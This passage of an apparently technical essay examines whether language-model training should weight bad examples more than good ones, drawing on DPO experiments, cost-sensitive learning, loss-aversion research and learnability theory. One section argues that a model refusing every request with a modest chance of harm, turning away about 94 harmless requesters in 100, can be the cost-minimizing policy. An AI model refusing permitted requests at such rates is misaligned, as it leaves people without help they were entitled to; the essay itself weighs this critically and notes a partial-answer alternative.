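The second problem is that, although the formula limits which answers DPO directly promotes, it doesn't stop the model from giving the good ones more consistently than its examples do. Pan and colleagues point out that with $\beta = 1$, and rejected answers from the reference model, DPO reproduces the distribution of chosen answers. But they trained with $\beta = 0.1$, which raises the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities to the tenth power. Suppose a better and a worse answer are equally common in both the reference model's output and the rejected data, while the better one makes up 60% of the chosen data. The trained model then gives the better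 answer 60% of the time with $\beta = 1$, and 98% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows that something like this happens in practice. In its simplest experiment, a small Llama model initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as one would expect. DPO that preferred three headings over two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Preferring two over three lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

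By this measure, the chosen answers were worse than what the model already wrote. Training on them still moved the model far beyond its starting point, because the rejected answers determined the direction of change, though not where it should stop.

Geng and colleagues then tried this at full scale, starting from the same Tülu 3 checkpoint that Pan and colleagues used. The chosen answers came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model about as good as the checkpoint (it averaged 57.5 over 11 benchmarks, and the checkpoint 57.2). The rejected answers came from a Qwen model half that size. DPO on these pairs raised the checkpoint's average to 63.4, while the official Tülu 3 preference data, with chosen answers from much stronger models, raised it to 63.0. On AlpacaEval, the model trained on the weak pairs scored 36.1, although the model that wrote the chosen answers scores only 17.8. Pan and colleagues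 got a similar score, 36.5, by pairing the best answers with the worst, though the two teams may have run the test differently.

This is hard to reconcile with a ceiling. The quality of the chosen answers still mattered up to a point. Answers from a Qwen model much weaker than the checkpoint brought smaller gains, but once the chosen answers were about as good as the checkpoint's own, improving them further added little.

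### When the rejected answer is nearly as good

Rejected answers matter most when they are nearly as good as the chosen ones. Geng and colleagues trained on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Gains grew as the difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers rose to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then leveled off. Two pairings made the model worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the largest Qwen model, and the rejected answers came from the second-largest in one and the third-largest in the other. The probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behavior, since even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

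Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, again starting from Tülu 3. They had 30 models answer each prompt and compared ways of picking two answers for a judge to label. Training on random pairs raised the average over four benchmarks by 4.6 points. Two methods designed to find the best answers often paired two strong ones, and gained only 2.3 and 1.6 points. Their own two methods, which looked for a strong answer and a weak one, gained 12.7 and 12.0. This suggests that good chosen answers aren't enough, since the methods designed to find them did worse than random choice.

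These results contradict the table above less than they seem to. Even the closest pairs in the table (best against high) differed by 2.3 points on the reward model's scale, so the experiment included no pairs of nearly equal quality. Pan and colleagues accept that DPO has nothing to learn when the two answers are almost the same.

*Instruction Quality Matters* (2026), however, points out that DPO learns little from a pair once the model separates the two answers by a wide margin. The factor that scales each update starts at 0.5 and drops below 0.05 when the margin inside $\sigma$ reaches 3. Better rejected answers are harder to separate from the chosen ones, so the updates stay larger for longer. Close pairs may therefore be useful late in training, but over the whole training runs that Melikidze and colleagues measured, pairs with a clear contrast did better.

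The practical advice seems to be to raise the chosen answers to at least the model's own level, and then to make sure the rejected ones are clearly worse. This advice is about data. None of these experiments changed the coefficient on the chosen or the rejected answers, so they don't show that good examples deserve a larger one. The five benchmarks of Pan and colleagues measure knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, instruction-following and general quality, so a developer who cares about one dangerous answer in ten thousand learns very little from them.

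### Refusing when the expected cost is lower

For rare and serious errors, it makes more sense to start from what the errors cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the standard theory for classifiers, in which a classifier should estimate how likely each possibility is and then take the action with the lowest expected cost. That can mean acting on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may be right to block a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

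Apply this to a model that must either answer a request or refuse it. Let $p$ be the probability that answering does harm, $c_h$ the cost of that harm and $c_r$ the cost of a needless refusal, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Answering then has an expected cost of $p\,c_h$, and refusing has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_r$. Refusing is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{c_r}{c_r + c_h}.$$

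If a harmful answer is 20 times as bad as a needless refusal, the model should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. Suppose 100 requests each carry a 6% chance of harm. Refusing them all would turn away about 94 people with harmless requests. Answering them all would do harm about six times, which is as bad as 120 needless refusals. So the model should refuse all 100, even though about 94% of its refusals will be needless.

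Anyone who counted those refusals would call the model badly over-cautious, but they follow from the costs assigned to errors, and nothing went wrong in training. If harm costs 10 instead of 20, the threshold for refusing rises to 9.1%, the total cost of answering falls to 60, and the model should answer all 100 requests. The better policy changes from answering to refusing when the cost of harm passes about 15.7. I doubt anyone can say whether the harm from a vaguely worrying chemistry question is 10 or 20 times as bad as a needless refusal, so reasonable developers could end up with opposite policies.

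The cost of an error also varies by request. In the card example, Elkan puts the cost of approving a fraudulent payment at the size of the payment, while annoying an honest customer costs about $20 whatever the amount. On those figures, the bank should block a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above roughly 15%, but a $1,000 payment when it is above 4%. By the same logic, a question about stopping a computer process and a question about growing a pathogen should have very different thresholds for refusal, and a single coefficient for all bad examples can't provide them. The exception that Ethayarajh and colleagues make for toxic text is a rough step in this direction.

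### From costs to training weights

Elkan also proves a rule for turning costs into weights. An ordinary classifier switches its decision at a probability of 50%. To move the switch to a threshold $t$, a developer multiplies the weight of the harmless training examples by $t/(1-t)$. For $t = 1/21$ that is 1/20, so each harmful example counts 20 times as much as each harmless one. This ratio of weights equals the ratio of the costs, which justifies the extra weight.

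But Elkan recommends against changing the balance of the training data for the classifiers of the time, because it had little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods. Elkan advises training on the data as they are, then applying the threshold to the classifier's probabilities. This also lets a developer who revises the costs move the threshold without retraining.

The probabilities also need correcting for base rates. Suppose half the requests in a safety dataset are harmful, and a classifier trained on it gives some request an 80% chance of being harmful, or odds of 4 to 1. If only one real request in 100 is harmful, the correct odds are 4 to 99, a probability of 3.9%. That is below the 4.8% threshold, so the model should answer. Without the correction, it would refuse this request and many others like it. The correction assumes that harmful and harmless requests each look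 the same in the dataset as in real use, which is doubtful for a dataset full of requests written to be difficult.

### Where the analogy with classifiers breaks down

A language model doesn't output a probability of harm before it writes, and its tendency to refuse is spread across its parameters. A developer therefore can't use Elkan's preferred method of adjusting a threshold after training. Putting a separate classifier in front of the model makes that method possible, but the costs of errors then determine the classifier's threshold, not how to weight the model's own training examples.

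A coefficient also has a different effect in a classifier than in a penalty on bad answers. When a classifier is trained with the usual logarithmic loss, counting harmful examples 20 times turns a true probability of harm of 1/21, or about 4.8%, into an estimate of 50%, where the loss is lowest. A penalty on the log-probability of a bad answer has no minimum. Cutting the answer's probability from 1% to 0.1% lowers the loss by 2.3, and cutting it again to 0.01% lowers the loss by another 2.3. Doubling the coefficient makes the model move away from the answer faster, but how far it moves depends on the anchor, the learning rate and when training ends. A developer who sets this coefficient to 20 because harm is 20 times as bad as a needless refusal therefore won't necessarily get a model that refuses when the probability of harm reaches 4.8%.

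Finally, a model can do more than refuse or answer in full. If asked which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, it can name the combinations to avoid and explain what to do after an accident, without describing how to produce the gas. Suppose such an answer carries a penalty of 0.3 when the request is harmless, because it leaves something out, and 2 when the request is harmful. For the 100 requests above, the total penalty is about 40, compared with 94 for refusing and 120 for answering in full. Over-refusal was the right policy in the example only because the model had no third option.

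Elkan's rule extends easily to extra options, since it picks whichever has the lowest expected loss, but it can't produce those options. If the careful answer is missing from the training data and the model rarely produces it unprompted, heavier penalties on harmful answers and refusals don't directly push the model toward it, and somebody has to supply a good example.

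## Does human negativity bias justify the asymmetry?

A developer who can't measure the harm errors do might use human psychology to decide how much extra weight to give bad examples. Psychologists have long reported that people have a negativity bias, meaning that a loss, an insult or a mistake affects them more than an equally large gain, compliment or success. For money, the standard estimate is that losses count a little more than twice as much as gains.

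Negativity bias could matter for training because it distorts the labels people give, because it is a good way to learn, or because it is part of what people want from an assistant. Each reason would lead to a different weighting of good and bad examples. The psychology is also less settled than the standard figure suggests.

### Equal events, unequal effects

In *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) reviewed research on moods, close relationships, child development, learning and many other areas. They concluded that bad events have larger, more consistent or longer-lasting effects than good ones in nearly every area. They were comparing single events of the same size, and they accept that many good events can outweigh one bad one.

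The reviewers did not search the literature systematically. They started from roughly 100 replies to their email to personality and social psychologists. This approach may have favored well-known demonstrations of the effect, but they also looked for exceptions and found hardly any. In a later interview, the British Psychological Society's *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, one of the reviewers still knew of no genuine exception "if all else is equal".

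It is difficult to compare rewards and punishments of equal size. Much research on learning rewards rats with food and punishes them with electric shocks, and nobody knows how much food is equivalent to a shock. Baumeister and colleagues describe a better design by Costantini and Hoving, in which some children could earn marbles and others started with the same number and could lose them. The children who could lose marbles did better at walking slowly along a board and at waiting before they answered. But both tasks require restraint, so the threat of a loss may help with restraint more than with learning in general.

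Another experiment in the review, by Tindall and Ratliff, is harder to interpret. They gave 540 schoolchildren a token for each correct answer, a loud noise for each wrong one, or both. The children who heard only the noise did best, and those who got both did no better than those who got only tokens. If punishment simply had more influence than reward, adding tokens shouldn't have removed the noise's advantage.

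Rozin and Royzman (2001), in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, distinguish several effects that the phrase "bad is stronger" combines. Suppose losing $100 feels as bad as winning $150 feels good. The loss then has a stronger effect per dollar, which they call negative potency. If losing $100 and winning $150 *together* still feels bad, when the two feelings should cancel out, that is negativity dominance, which they consider the most robust form of the bias. Their examples include a cockroach that ruins a good meal by touching it, whereas no food could make a plate of cockroaches appetizing.

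Giving bad examples a larger coefficient resembles potency, but it can't reproduce dominance, which concerns how people judge a mixture, such as an answer with nine true sentences and one false one.

Rozin and Royzman also acknowledge a large literature on positive biases. For example, people use positive words more often than negative ones and tend to view the world favorably. One explanation, which they take from Guido Peeters and colleagues, is that bad events are rarer than good ones but more urgent, so it is useful to expect good events while watching for bad ones.

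### Hearing only "wrong"

The human experiments closest to training on one kind of label use concept-attainment tasks, in which a person sorts items to discover a hidden rule. The experimenter says "right" after correct choices and nothing after errors, or "wrong" after errors and nothing after correct choices. Buss and Buss suggested in 1956 that "wrong" was more effective. Bourne objected ten years later that people in these experiments had made more errors than correct choices, so those who heard "wrong" had simply received more feedback.

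Siegel and Downey tested this objection on two groups of 20 students in *The relative effectiveness of positive and negative information feedback* (1970). They controlled how often students heard each word and expected the difference to disappear, but the students who heard only "wrong" still did significantly better.

The experiment was small, and the word "right" may explain part of the result. In a related conditioning task, people who heard only "right" learned more slowly than people who heard only "correct", perhaps because "right" can also be a vague acknowledgment.

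A different kind of task gives nearly the opposite result. In *Contiguity and reinforcement factors in multiple-choice verbal learning*, people chose among several answers and later saw the same items again. They repeated a choice more often after hearing "right", but at about the chance rate after hearing "wrong". The psychologist Edward Thorndike had found the same pattern. Whether "wrong" had any effect depends on how often people would have repeated a choice without feedback. With five options, the chance rate is 20%. If people would have repeated 35% of their choices out of habit, a fall to 20% is a sizable effect.

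These experiments also differ from training because the students can learn from silence. A student who hears only "wrong" can work out that silence means "right", and so learns from every choice, whereas a language model trained only on bad examples gets no update from an answer that nobody penalizes.

### How much more do losses count?

The standard figure for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more than an equal gain, comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. Prospect theory describes how people choose between risky options, and it measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what a person has now. With the median values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, an outcome of $x$ dollars has the subjective value

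$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x < 0. \end{cases}$$

The 2.25 is the loss-aversion coefficient, lambda ($\lambda$). Winning $100 has a value of about 58, and losing $100 a value of about −129. The exponent makes each additional dollar matter slightly less than the one before.

Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions. In one set of questions, the students said how large a prize they would need to accept a bet with an even chance of winning the prize or losing a given amount. The median student wanted $61 to risk $25, $202 to risk $100 and $280 to risk $150. Each student received a flat $25, so nobody won or lost money on these choices. Tversky and Kahneman defend this by citing other experiments in which real payments made little difference.

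Ethayarajh and colleagues built KTO from this value function but replaced $\lambda$ with two coefficients that the developer chooses, so developers don't have to use 2.25.

Researchers dispute whether loss aversion is a general rule. Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that, on balance, losses do not have more impact than gains. Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, replied that this conclusion was overstated, though they thought the broader message worthwhile. Even Rozin and Royzman, who argue for a general negativity bias, write that loss aversion "does not always occur".

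Averages across many studies show loss aversion. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles published between 1992 and 2017. The mean loss-aversion coefficient, $\lambda$, was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10. According to The Behavioral Scientist's *Loss aversion*, correcting for signs of publication bias lowers the mean to about 1.74.

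Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) reports two earlier meta-analyses that found smaller values for loss aversion. Neumann and Böckenholt estimated 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, from 33 studies of how consumers choose brands. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart estimated 1.31 from 17 studies of gambles that mix gains and losses.

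So losses probably count for more than gains on average, but this literature could justify a multiplier anywhere from 1.3 to 2.25. These values describe how people choose between outcomes, not how fast they learn from them.

### When people learn more from success

A good deal of evidence on learning points the other way. In *Not Learning From Failure*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019) asked people questions with two possible answers and told them whether they had answered correctly, so "wrong" identified the correct answer as surely as "right" did. Yet across five studies with 1,674 participants, people learned less from being told they were wrong than from being told they were right. They learned equally well from other people's failures and successes, which suggests that their own failures had made them stop paying attention.

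*Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* identifies a flaw in the main task, which scores a repeated answer as correct after success but as incorrect after failure. Even if nobody learned anything and 70% of people stuck with their first answer, the success group would score 70% and the failure group 30%.

*Learning from failure* (2024) describes six further experiments with 1,306 people. The disadvantage of failure appeared again in most of them, but replication doesn't fix a flaw in how the task is scored. In the last experiment, people received a short explanation of the underlying rule after the feedback. The disadvantage disappeared, and in some conditions people learned new material better after failure. Being told "wrong" seems most useful when an explanation follows, and a penalty on a bad answer doesn't include one.

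In any case, hurt pride is a poor guide to a training algorithm. A gradient update doesn't get smaller because the label was discouraging.

Another line of research fits a simple learning rule to people's choices. The learner keeps an estimate $Q$ of how good an option is, and after each outcome moves it toward the reward $r$:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much each outcome changes a person's expectation. Researchers can use one rate, $\alpha_+$, for outcomes that are better than expected and another, $\alpha_-$, for outcomes that are worse. Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues did this in *Behavioural and Neural Characterization of Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and found that people's $\alpha_+$ tended to be higher than their $\alpha_-$. Palminteri and Lebreton review later work in *The Computational Roots of Positivity and Confirmation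 Biases in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They describe a similar pattern in many tasks and interpret it partly as a tendency to learn more from whatever confirms one's own choice.

The bias toward good surprises need not be a mistake. Cazé and van der Meer showed in *Adaptive Properties of Differential Learning Rates for Positive and Negative Outcomes* (2013) that the best asymmetry depends on how common rewards are. The core of the argument takes a few lines. If an option pays 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, its estimate settles on average where the upward and downward steps balance, which is where $p\,\alpha_+(1-Q) = (1-p)\,\alpha_-\,Q$. Solving for $Q$ gives

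$$Q = \frac{p\,\alpha_+}{p\,\alpha_+ + (1-p)\,\alpha_-}.$$

The learner has to tell the better of two options from the worse, which is easier when the two estimates are far apart. The table shows the gap between them:

| Chances of reward | Equal rates | Good surprises count 4 times | Bad surprises count 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 80% and 90% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

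When rewards are rare, extra weight on good outcomes nearly doubles the gap, and extra weight on bad ones shrinks it by two thirds. When rewards are common, the reverse is true.

Reinforcement learning for language models already does something similar when it shifts the rewards in a batch to average zero, because the rarer kind of answer then gets the larger reward or penalty. The analogy is loose, because a language model doesn't keep a separate estimate for each possible answer. But it suggests that a fixed preference for bad examples is better suited to a model that usually succeeds than to one that usually fails.

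### Trainers who lean positive, and judges who drift

People also behave differently when they give rewards than when they receive them. Knox and Stone reported in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) that when people train software agents by giving feedback, the feedback leans positive. Ho and colleagues argue in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019) that people use rewards to tell the learner something, such as "yes, that way".

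An algorithm that treats such signals as points to collect can fail badly. Suppose a trainer gives a robot +2 for each step toward a door and −1 for each step away from it. The robot gains a point each time it steps back and then forward, so it can earn more by pacing forever than by leaving. Doubling the penalty would cancel that gain. This is a real argument for giving bad feedback more weight, but it depends on people being too generous, which is nearly the opposite of negativity bias.

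Language models now do much of the judging in place of people, and they may have their own asymmetry. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models whether pieces of code were ready for production, whether comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Each item came either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts in the same conversation, which were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. A mostly negative history changed the frequency of the models' verdicts by 16.9 percentage points on average, compared with 11.1 points for a mostly positive history on the same items, a ratio of 1.52.

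Those averages ignore the direction of the effect, which is in doubt. Temkit concludes that history, even when balanced, makes models more likely to answer "no". But the paper defines the score for a negative history as the *increase* in "no" verdicts, and that score averaged −11 points, which would mean fewer "no" verdicts. In a follow-up on code review with two small models, negative and positive histories both made "yes" more likely. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a run of negative verdicts changes a judge's later verdicts than that it makes them harsher.

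Either way, the effect comes from text in the conversation, not from training. Temkit's remedy is to judge each item in a fresh conversation, which doesn't require changing the weight on bad examples.

### Correcting the raters

If negativity bias affects the people who label answers, it is already in the data, and a developer who wants accurate labels should give bad examples less weight. Suppose one answer saves the user 30 minutes but contains a mistake that takes 20 minutes to fix, and another saves 5 minutes and contains no mistake. The first saves more time overall, 10 minutes compared with 5. A rater who counts losses double scores it at 30 − 40 = −10 and prefers the second. If the rater labels answers one at a time, the first gets a thumbs-down, and a training loss that doubles the weight of bad examples then applies the bias a second time.

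Negativity dominance would make this worse. If one false sentence makes an otherwise good answer seem worthless, the rater rejects the whole answer, and training may lower the probability of its correct sentences too.

A developer would need to measure the bias in ratings of answers to correct it properly, since a figure from gambling experiments may not apply to them. The developer could record how many minutes each answer saves or wastes, then check whether ratings fall more for each minute wasted than they rise for each minute saved. Ratings could lean positive instead, as they did among Knox and Stone's trainers and the chatbot users in *CharacterFlywheel* who gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation. Raters who are too generous would need the opposite correction from raters who are too harsh.

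### Copying a bias that helped people survive

Baumeister and colleagues think negativity bias evolved because missing an opportunity usually leads only to regret, while ignoring a danger even once can kill. One could argue from this that a learning system should have the same bias.

Mistakes in training do less harm than mistakes in the wild, so the evolutionary argument doesn't justify the asymmetry on its own. A model that writes a disk-erasing command during training erases nothing, and the developer can sample another thousand answers. The harm comes after release, and its size depends on what users do with the answers. The argument therefore depends on how much harm bad answers do after release, which psychology doesn't measure.

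A bias that keeps an animal alive can also make it learn less. An animal that flees from every rustle in the grass is safer from snakes, but it never finds out that most rustles are the wind. Similarly, on-policy training gives a model no feedback on the kinds of answers it has stopped attempting, even if most of them would have been good.

Human behavior doesn't settle whether training should learn more from bad examples or good ones. People seem to weigh losses more when they choose between gambles, but good surprises more when they learn from repeated choices. Training resembles the second situation more than the first. Justifying a negativity bias in training would require evidence that a model trained with it does better at the developer's task than the same model trained without it.

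### Putting loss aversion into the goal

Perhaps users care more about losses than gains, and an assistant that serves them should too. Suppose an AI agent can try an automatic fix that is equally likely to save its user three hours or waste two. The fix saves time on average, but a user whose loss aversion $\lambda$ is above 1.5 would rather not risk it (ignoring the slight curvature in the value function). Published estimates of $\lambda$ fall on both sides of 1.5, so the agent would try the fix if it used the lowest estimate and decline if it used the highest.

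It also isn't clear that people would want an assistant to share their loss aversion. Someone who turns down one coin flip to win $150 or lose $100 may just dislike risk, but turning down 100 of them gives up $2,500 on average, which they might well see as a mistake. An assistant makes the same kind of choice many times, so a developer would need to know whether users still endorse their loss aversion after seeing its total effect.

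Even if they do, this doesn't necessarily justify extra weight on harmful answers, because the effect depends on what counts as a loss. In the earlier choice between answering a worrying request and refusing it, the threshold for refusing was a 9.1% chance of harm if harm was 10 times as bad as a needless refusal. If users expect help, a needless refusal is also a loss to them. Loss aversion then multiplies both losses by the same $\lambda$, so the threshold stays at 9.1%. If users expect nothing, a needless refusal is only a missed gain, and $\lambda$ multiplies the harm alone. With a $\lambda$ of 2, harm counts 20 times as much as a needless refusal, and the threshold falls to 4.8%. For a request with a 6% chance of harm, the model should therefore answer users who expect help and refuse those who don't, even though both groups are equally averse to losses.

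## Does a bad example carry more information?

Apart from human psychology, a bad example might deserve extra weight because a model could learn more from it. Two correct results support this idea, though less than they seem to. In information theory, the rarer of two labels carries more bits. In learning theory, some tasks are impossible for a learner that sees only good examples.

### Rare labels are surprising

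An event with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of information, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. If 5% of a model's answers are bad, the label "bad" carries 4.3 bits and the label "good" carries only 0.07. Among 1,000 labeled answers, the 50 "bad" labels carry about 216 bits in total and the 950 "good" labels about 70.

On a math problem that the model solves 5% of the time, the figures are reversed, and a "good" label carries 4.3 bits. So this is an argument for learning more from whichever label is rarer, much like the earlier calculation about learning rates for good and bad surprises.

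Bits measure how hard a label was to predict, not how much it helps the model write a better answer. Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers, 950 of them good, so a model that picks one at random succeeds 95% of the time. If someone labels one answer bad, the model can avoid it, which raises its success rate to 950 in 999, or 95.1%. If someone labels one answer good, the model can repeat it and succeed every time. The good label is far more useful, even though it carries only 0.07 bits and the bad label carries 4.3. When only 50 of the 1,000 answers are good, a bad label barely raises the success rate above 5%, while a good label still raises it to 100%.

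This comparison understates the value of bad examples, because real learners generalize. If all 50 bad answers invent a command option, as `python --stop` does, a learner that works out what is wrong with one of them can avoid the other 49. The comparison also overstates the value of good examples, since repeating one answer is useless when the next user asks something else. In both cases, the learner has to infer the boundary between good and bad answers from a few examples.

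### What good examples can't rule out

E. Mark Gold studied this kind of inference in 1967. He defined a language as a set of strings (abstract reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography), so it could be all grammatical English sentences or all acceptable answers to a question. A teacher secretly picks one language from a list that the learner knows, then shows examples one at a time. Gold compared two ways of presenting the examples. A "text" includes every string in the language at least once and no others. An "informant" includes every possible string, labeled by whether it belongs to the language. The learner guesses after each example, and succeeds if its guesses eventually become correct and stay that way.

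Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, explain why a text is often not enough, using whole numbers in place of sentences. In a simplified version of their example, the secret set is either all whole numbers, including negative ones, or all whole numbers from some lowest number up, such as −3.

The teacher shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "0 and up", which it must eventually do because that may be the secret set. The teacher then shows −1 and continues upward until the learner guesses "−1 and up", then shows −2, and so on. Every whole number eventually appears, so the secret set is "all whole numbers", but the learner never settles on that answer. A learner that changed its guess less readily would fail on one of the smaller sets instead.

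Labels make the task easy. The learner guesses "all whole numbers" until the teacher labels a number bad, then guesses that the set starts just above the highest number labeled bad so far. If the set starts at −3, the teacher must eventually label −4 bad, and from then on the guess is right.

A good example can never contradict a guess that is too broad. If a learner wrongly believes that Python has a `--stop` option, every correct command it sees is consistent with that belief.

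Conversely, a bad example can never contradict a guess that is too narrow. If a learner's rule is to refuse every question containing the word "kill", no number of harmful answers labeled bad will show that the rule is wrong. Good and bad examples therefore correct opposite mistakes. Gold compared good examples alone with good and bad examples together, so the result supports using some of each but doesn't support a larger coefficient on the bad ones.

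Practical learners can also learn from what is missing from their data. If `--stop` never appears in millions of Python commands, a model that estimates probabilities will treat it as unlikely. In Gold's setting, a string's absence doesn't show that it is invalid, because the teacher can withhold a valid string for any length of time.

### Writing, covering and checking

A language model only has to write some acceptable answers, not identify all of them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that this easier task is possible from good examples alone, for any collection of infinite languages that can be numbered first, second, third and so on. In the number game, the learner adds one to the highest number it has seen, which gives a valid answer wherever the set starts. This proof is a strong argument against the idea that bad examples are indispensable.

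The drawback is that the output can be very narrow. The learner in the number game never writes a negative number, even if all of them are valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm keeps a series of candidate languages that fit the examples so far and moves to smaller and smaller ones to avoid mistakes. A chatbot that worked this way would be accurate but would give only a small part of the answers it could give.

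In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) ask whether a learner can avoid this narrowness. The learner must eventually be able to produce every valid string it hasn't seen, and no invalid ones. In the number game, it would need to know where the set starts, which it can't find out. They prove that good examples alone are insufficient for most collections of languages, at least for a large class of models, including those that predict one token at a time. When the learner also gets bad examples, the task becomes possible for every countable list of languages.

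Kalavasis and colleagues draw the examples at random rather than letting a hostile teacher choose them. The difficulty remains because a string that hasn't appeared may be either invalid or just rare.

Full coverage is a demanding requirement, and researchers have since studied weaker versions. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes one by Kleinberg and Wei that allows the model to miss infinitely many valid strings and measures how densely its output fills the language. Researchers are still studying how much a learner can achieve from good examples alone, as *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) shows.

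Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, apply the same framework to a checker for hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. The checker receives true statements one by one, can test whether the model would produce any given statement, and must eventually decide correctly whether the model ever produces a false one. They prove that this is exactly as hard as Gold's task when the checker learns only from true statements. If the model in the number game writes −5, the checker can't determine whether −5 is false or is true but hasn't appeared yet.

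(Their own example of an impossible case is the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. That case is in fact solvable, because the smallest number that ever appears identifies the set. The theorem doesn't depend on it.)

When the checker also gets false statements labeled as false, detection is possible for every countable list. In the proof, the checker ignores the true statements and tests whether the model would produce any of the statements labeled false so far. If it would, the checker reports a hallucination.

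Bad examples have a striking advantage here, but the method just looks statements up in a list. It works because every false statement eventually appears with a label, and nobody could label every falsehood about the world. In practice, a bad example is valuable if the model learns from it to avoid *other* errors, and the proof doesn't rely on that kind of generalization or show that it happens.

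Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many bad examples a checker needs and what happens when some labels are wrong. They also assume that every statement is either true or false. That assumption suits a claim about capital cities much better than an explanation of inflation, which can be true and still bore an economist.

The paper's conclusion that labeled errors are fundamentally necessary for detection is too strong as practical advice. SelfCheckGPT, a method the paper describes, needs no labeled errors. It samples several answers to the same question and looks for disagreement. This won't solve the general case, but a detector can be useful without doing so.

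### Doing without one kind of label

Gold's learner either sees bad examples with labels or doesn't see them at all. Developers are often in between, with some labeled examples of one kind and many unlabeled ones. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning trains a classifier from good examples and unlabeled data, using simple algebra to make up for the missing labels.

Let $q$ be the share of all answers that are good, which statisticians call the class prior. Let $A_g$, $A_b$ and $A_u$ be the shares of good, bad and unlabeled answers that the classifier accepts. It makes an error when it rejects a good answer or accepts a bad one, so its error rate is

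$$q(1-A_g) + (1-q)A_b.$$

Without labeled bad answers, the developer can't measure $A_b$. But the unlabeled pile is a mixture of good and bad answers, so

$$A_u = qA_g + (1-q)A_b.$$

Rearranging this gives $(1-q)A_b = A_u - qA_g$, and the error rate becomes

$$q(1-A_g) + A_u - qA_g,$$

which contains nothing about labeled bad answers. Suppose 70% of answers are good, and the classifier accepts 95% of the known good ones and 74% of the unlabeled ones. Good answers account for 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5 points of that 74%. The other 7.5 points must be bad answers that it wrongly accepted. It also wrongly rejects 3.5%, so its total error is 11%.

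*Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) found that this formula fails when the classifier is a large neural network. The network can memorize the labeled good examples and accept only those. Then $A_g$ is measured as 1 and $A_u$ as 0, and the estimated error is −70%. No classifier can have a negative error rate, but training minimizes the estimate, so it rewards memorization.

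Their correction stops the estimated share of wrongly accepted bad answers from falling below zero:

$$q(1-A_g) + \max\{0,\; A_u - qA_g\}.$$

Training uses a smooth loss in place of these error rates. When the second term falls too low on a small batch of data, their algorithm takes a step in the opposite direction to undo some of the memorization.

Kiryo and colleagues tested this by separating even from odd handwritten digits. PU learning had 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits, while ordinary learning had 100 labeled even digits and 50 labeled odd ones. With the uncorrected formula, PU learning had a lower error rate on new digits than ordinary learning at first, but a higher one by the end. The corrected version finished with the lowest error rate, without any labeled odd digits. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) still builds on this correction to handle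 data in which one class is much rarer.

Negative-unlabeled (NU) learning is the mirror image, with labeled bad answers and no labeled good ones. Its error rate is

$$(1-q)A_b + (1-A_u) - (1-q)(1-A_b).$$

The last two terms are the share of all answers that the classifier rejects minus the share that are bad and rejected, which leaves the share that are good but wrongly rejected.

### When one kind of label beats two

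Surprisingly, throwing away all the labels of one kind can help if unlabeled data take their place. Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, worked out when. With $n_g$ labeled good examples, $n_b$ labeled bad ones and $n_u$ unlabeled ones, PU learning has a better guarantee than ordinary learning from both kinds of label if

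$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{n_g}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_u}} < \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{n_b}},$$

and NU learning has a better one if

$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{n_b}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_u}} < \frac{q}{\sqrt{n_g}}.$$

Take 100 labeled examples of each kind and 10,000 unlabeled ones, and suppose 95% of answers are good. The NU condition is 0.005 + 0.01 < 0.095, which holds easily. The table gives the upper limit on each method's extra error compared with the best available classifier, leaving out a factor that all three share:

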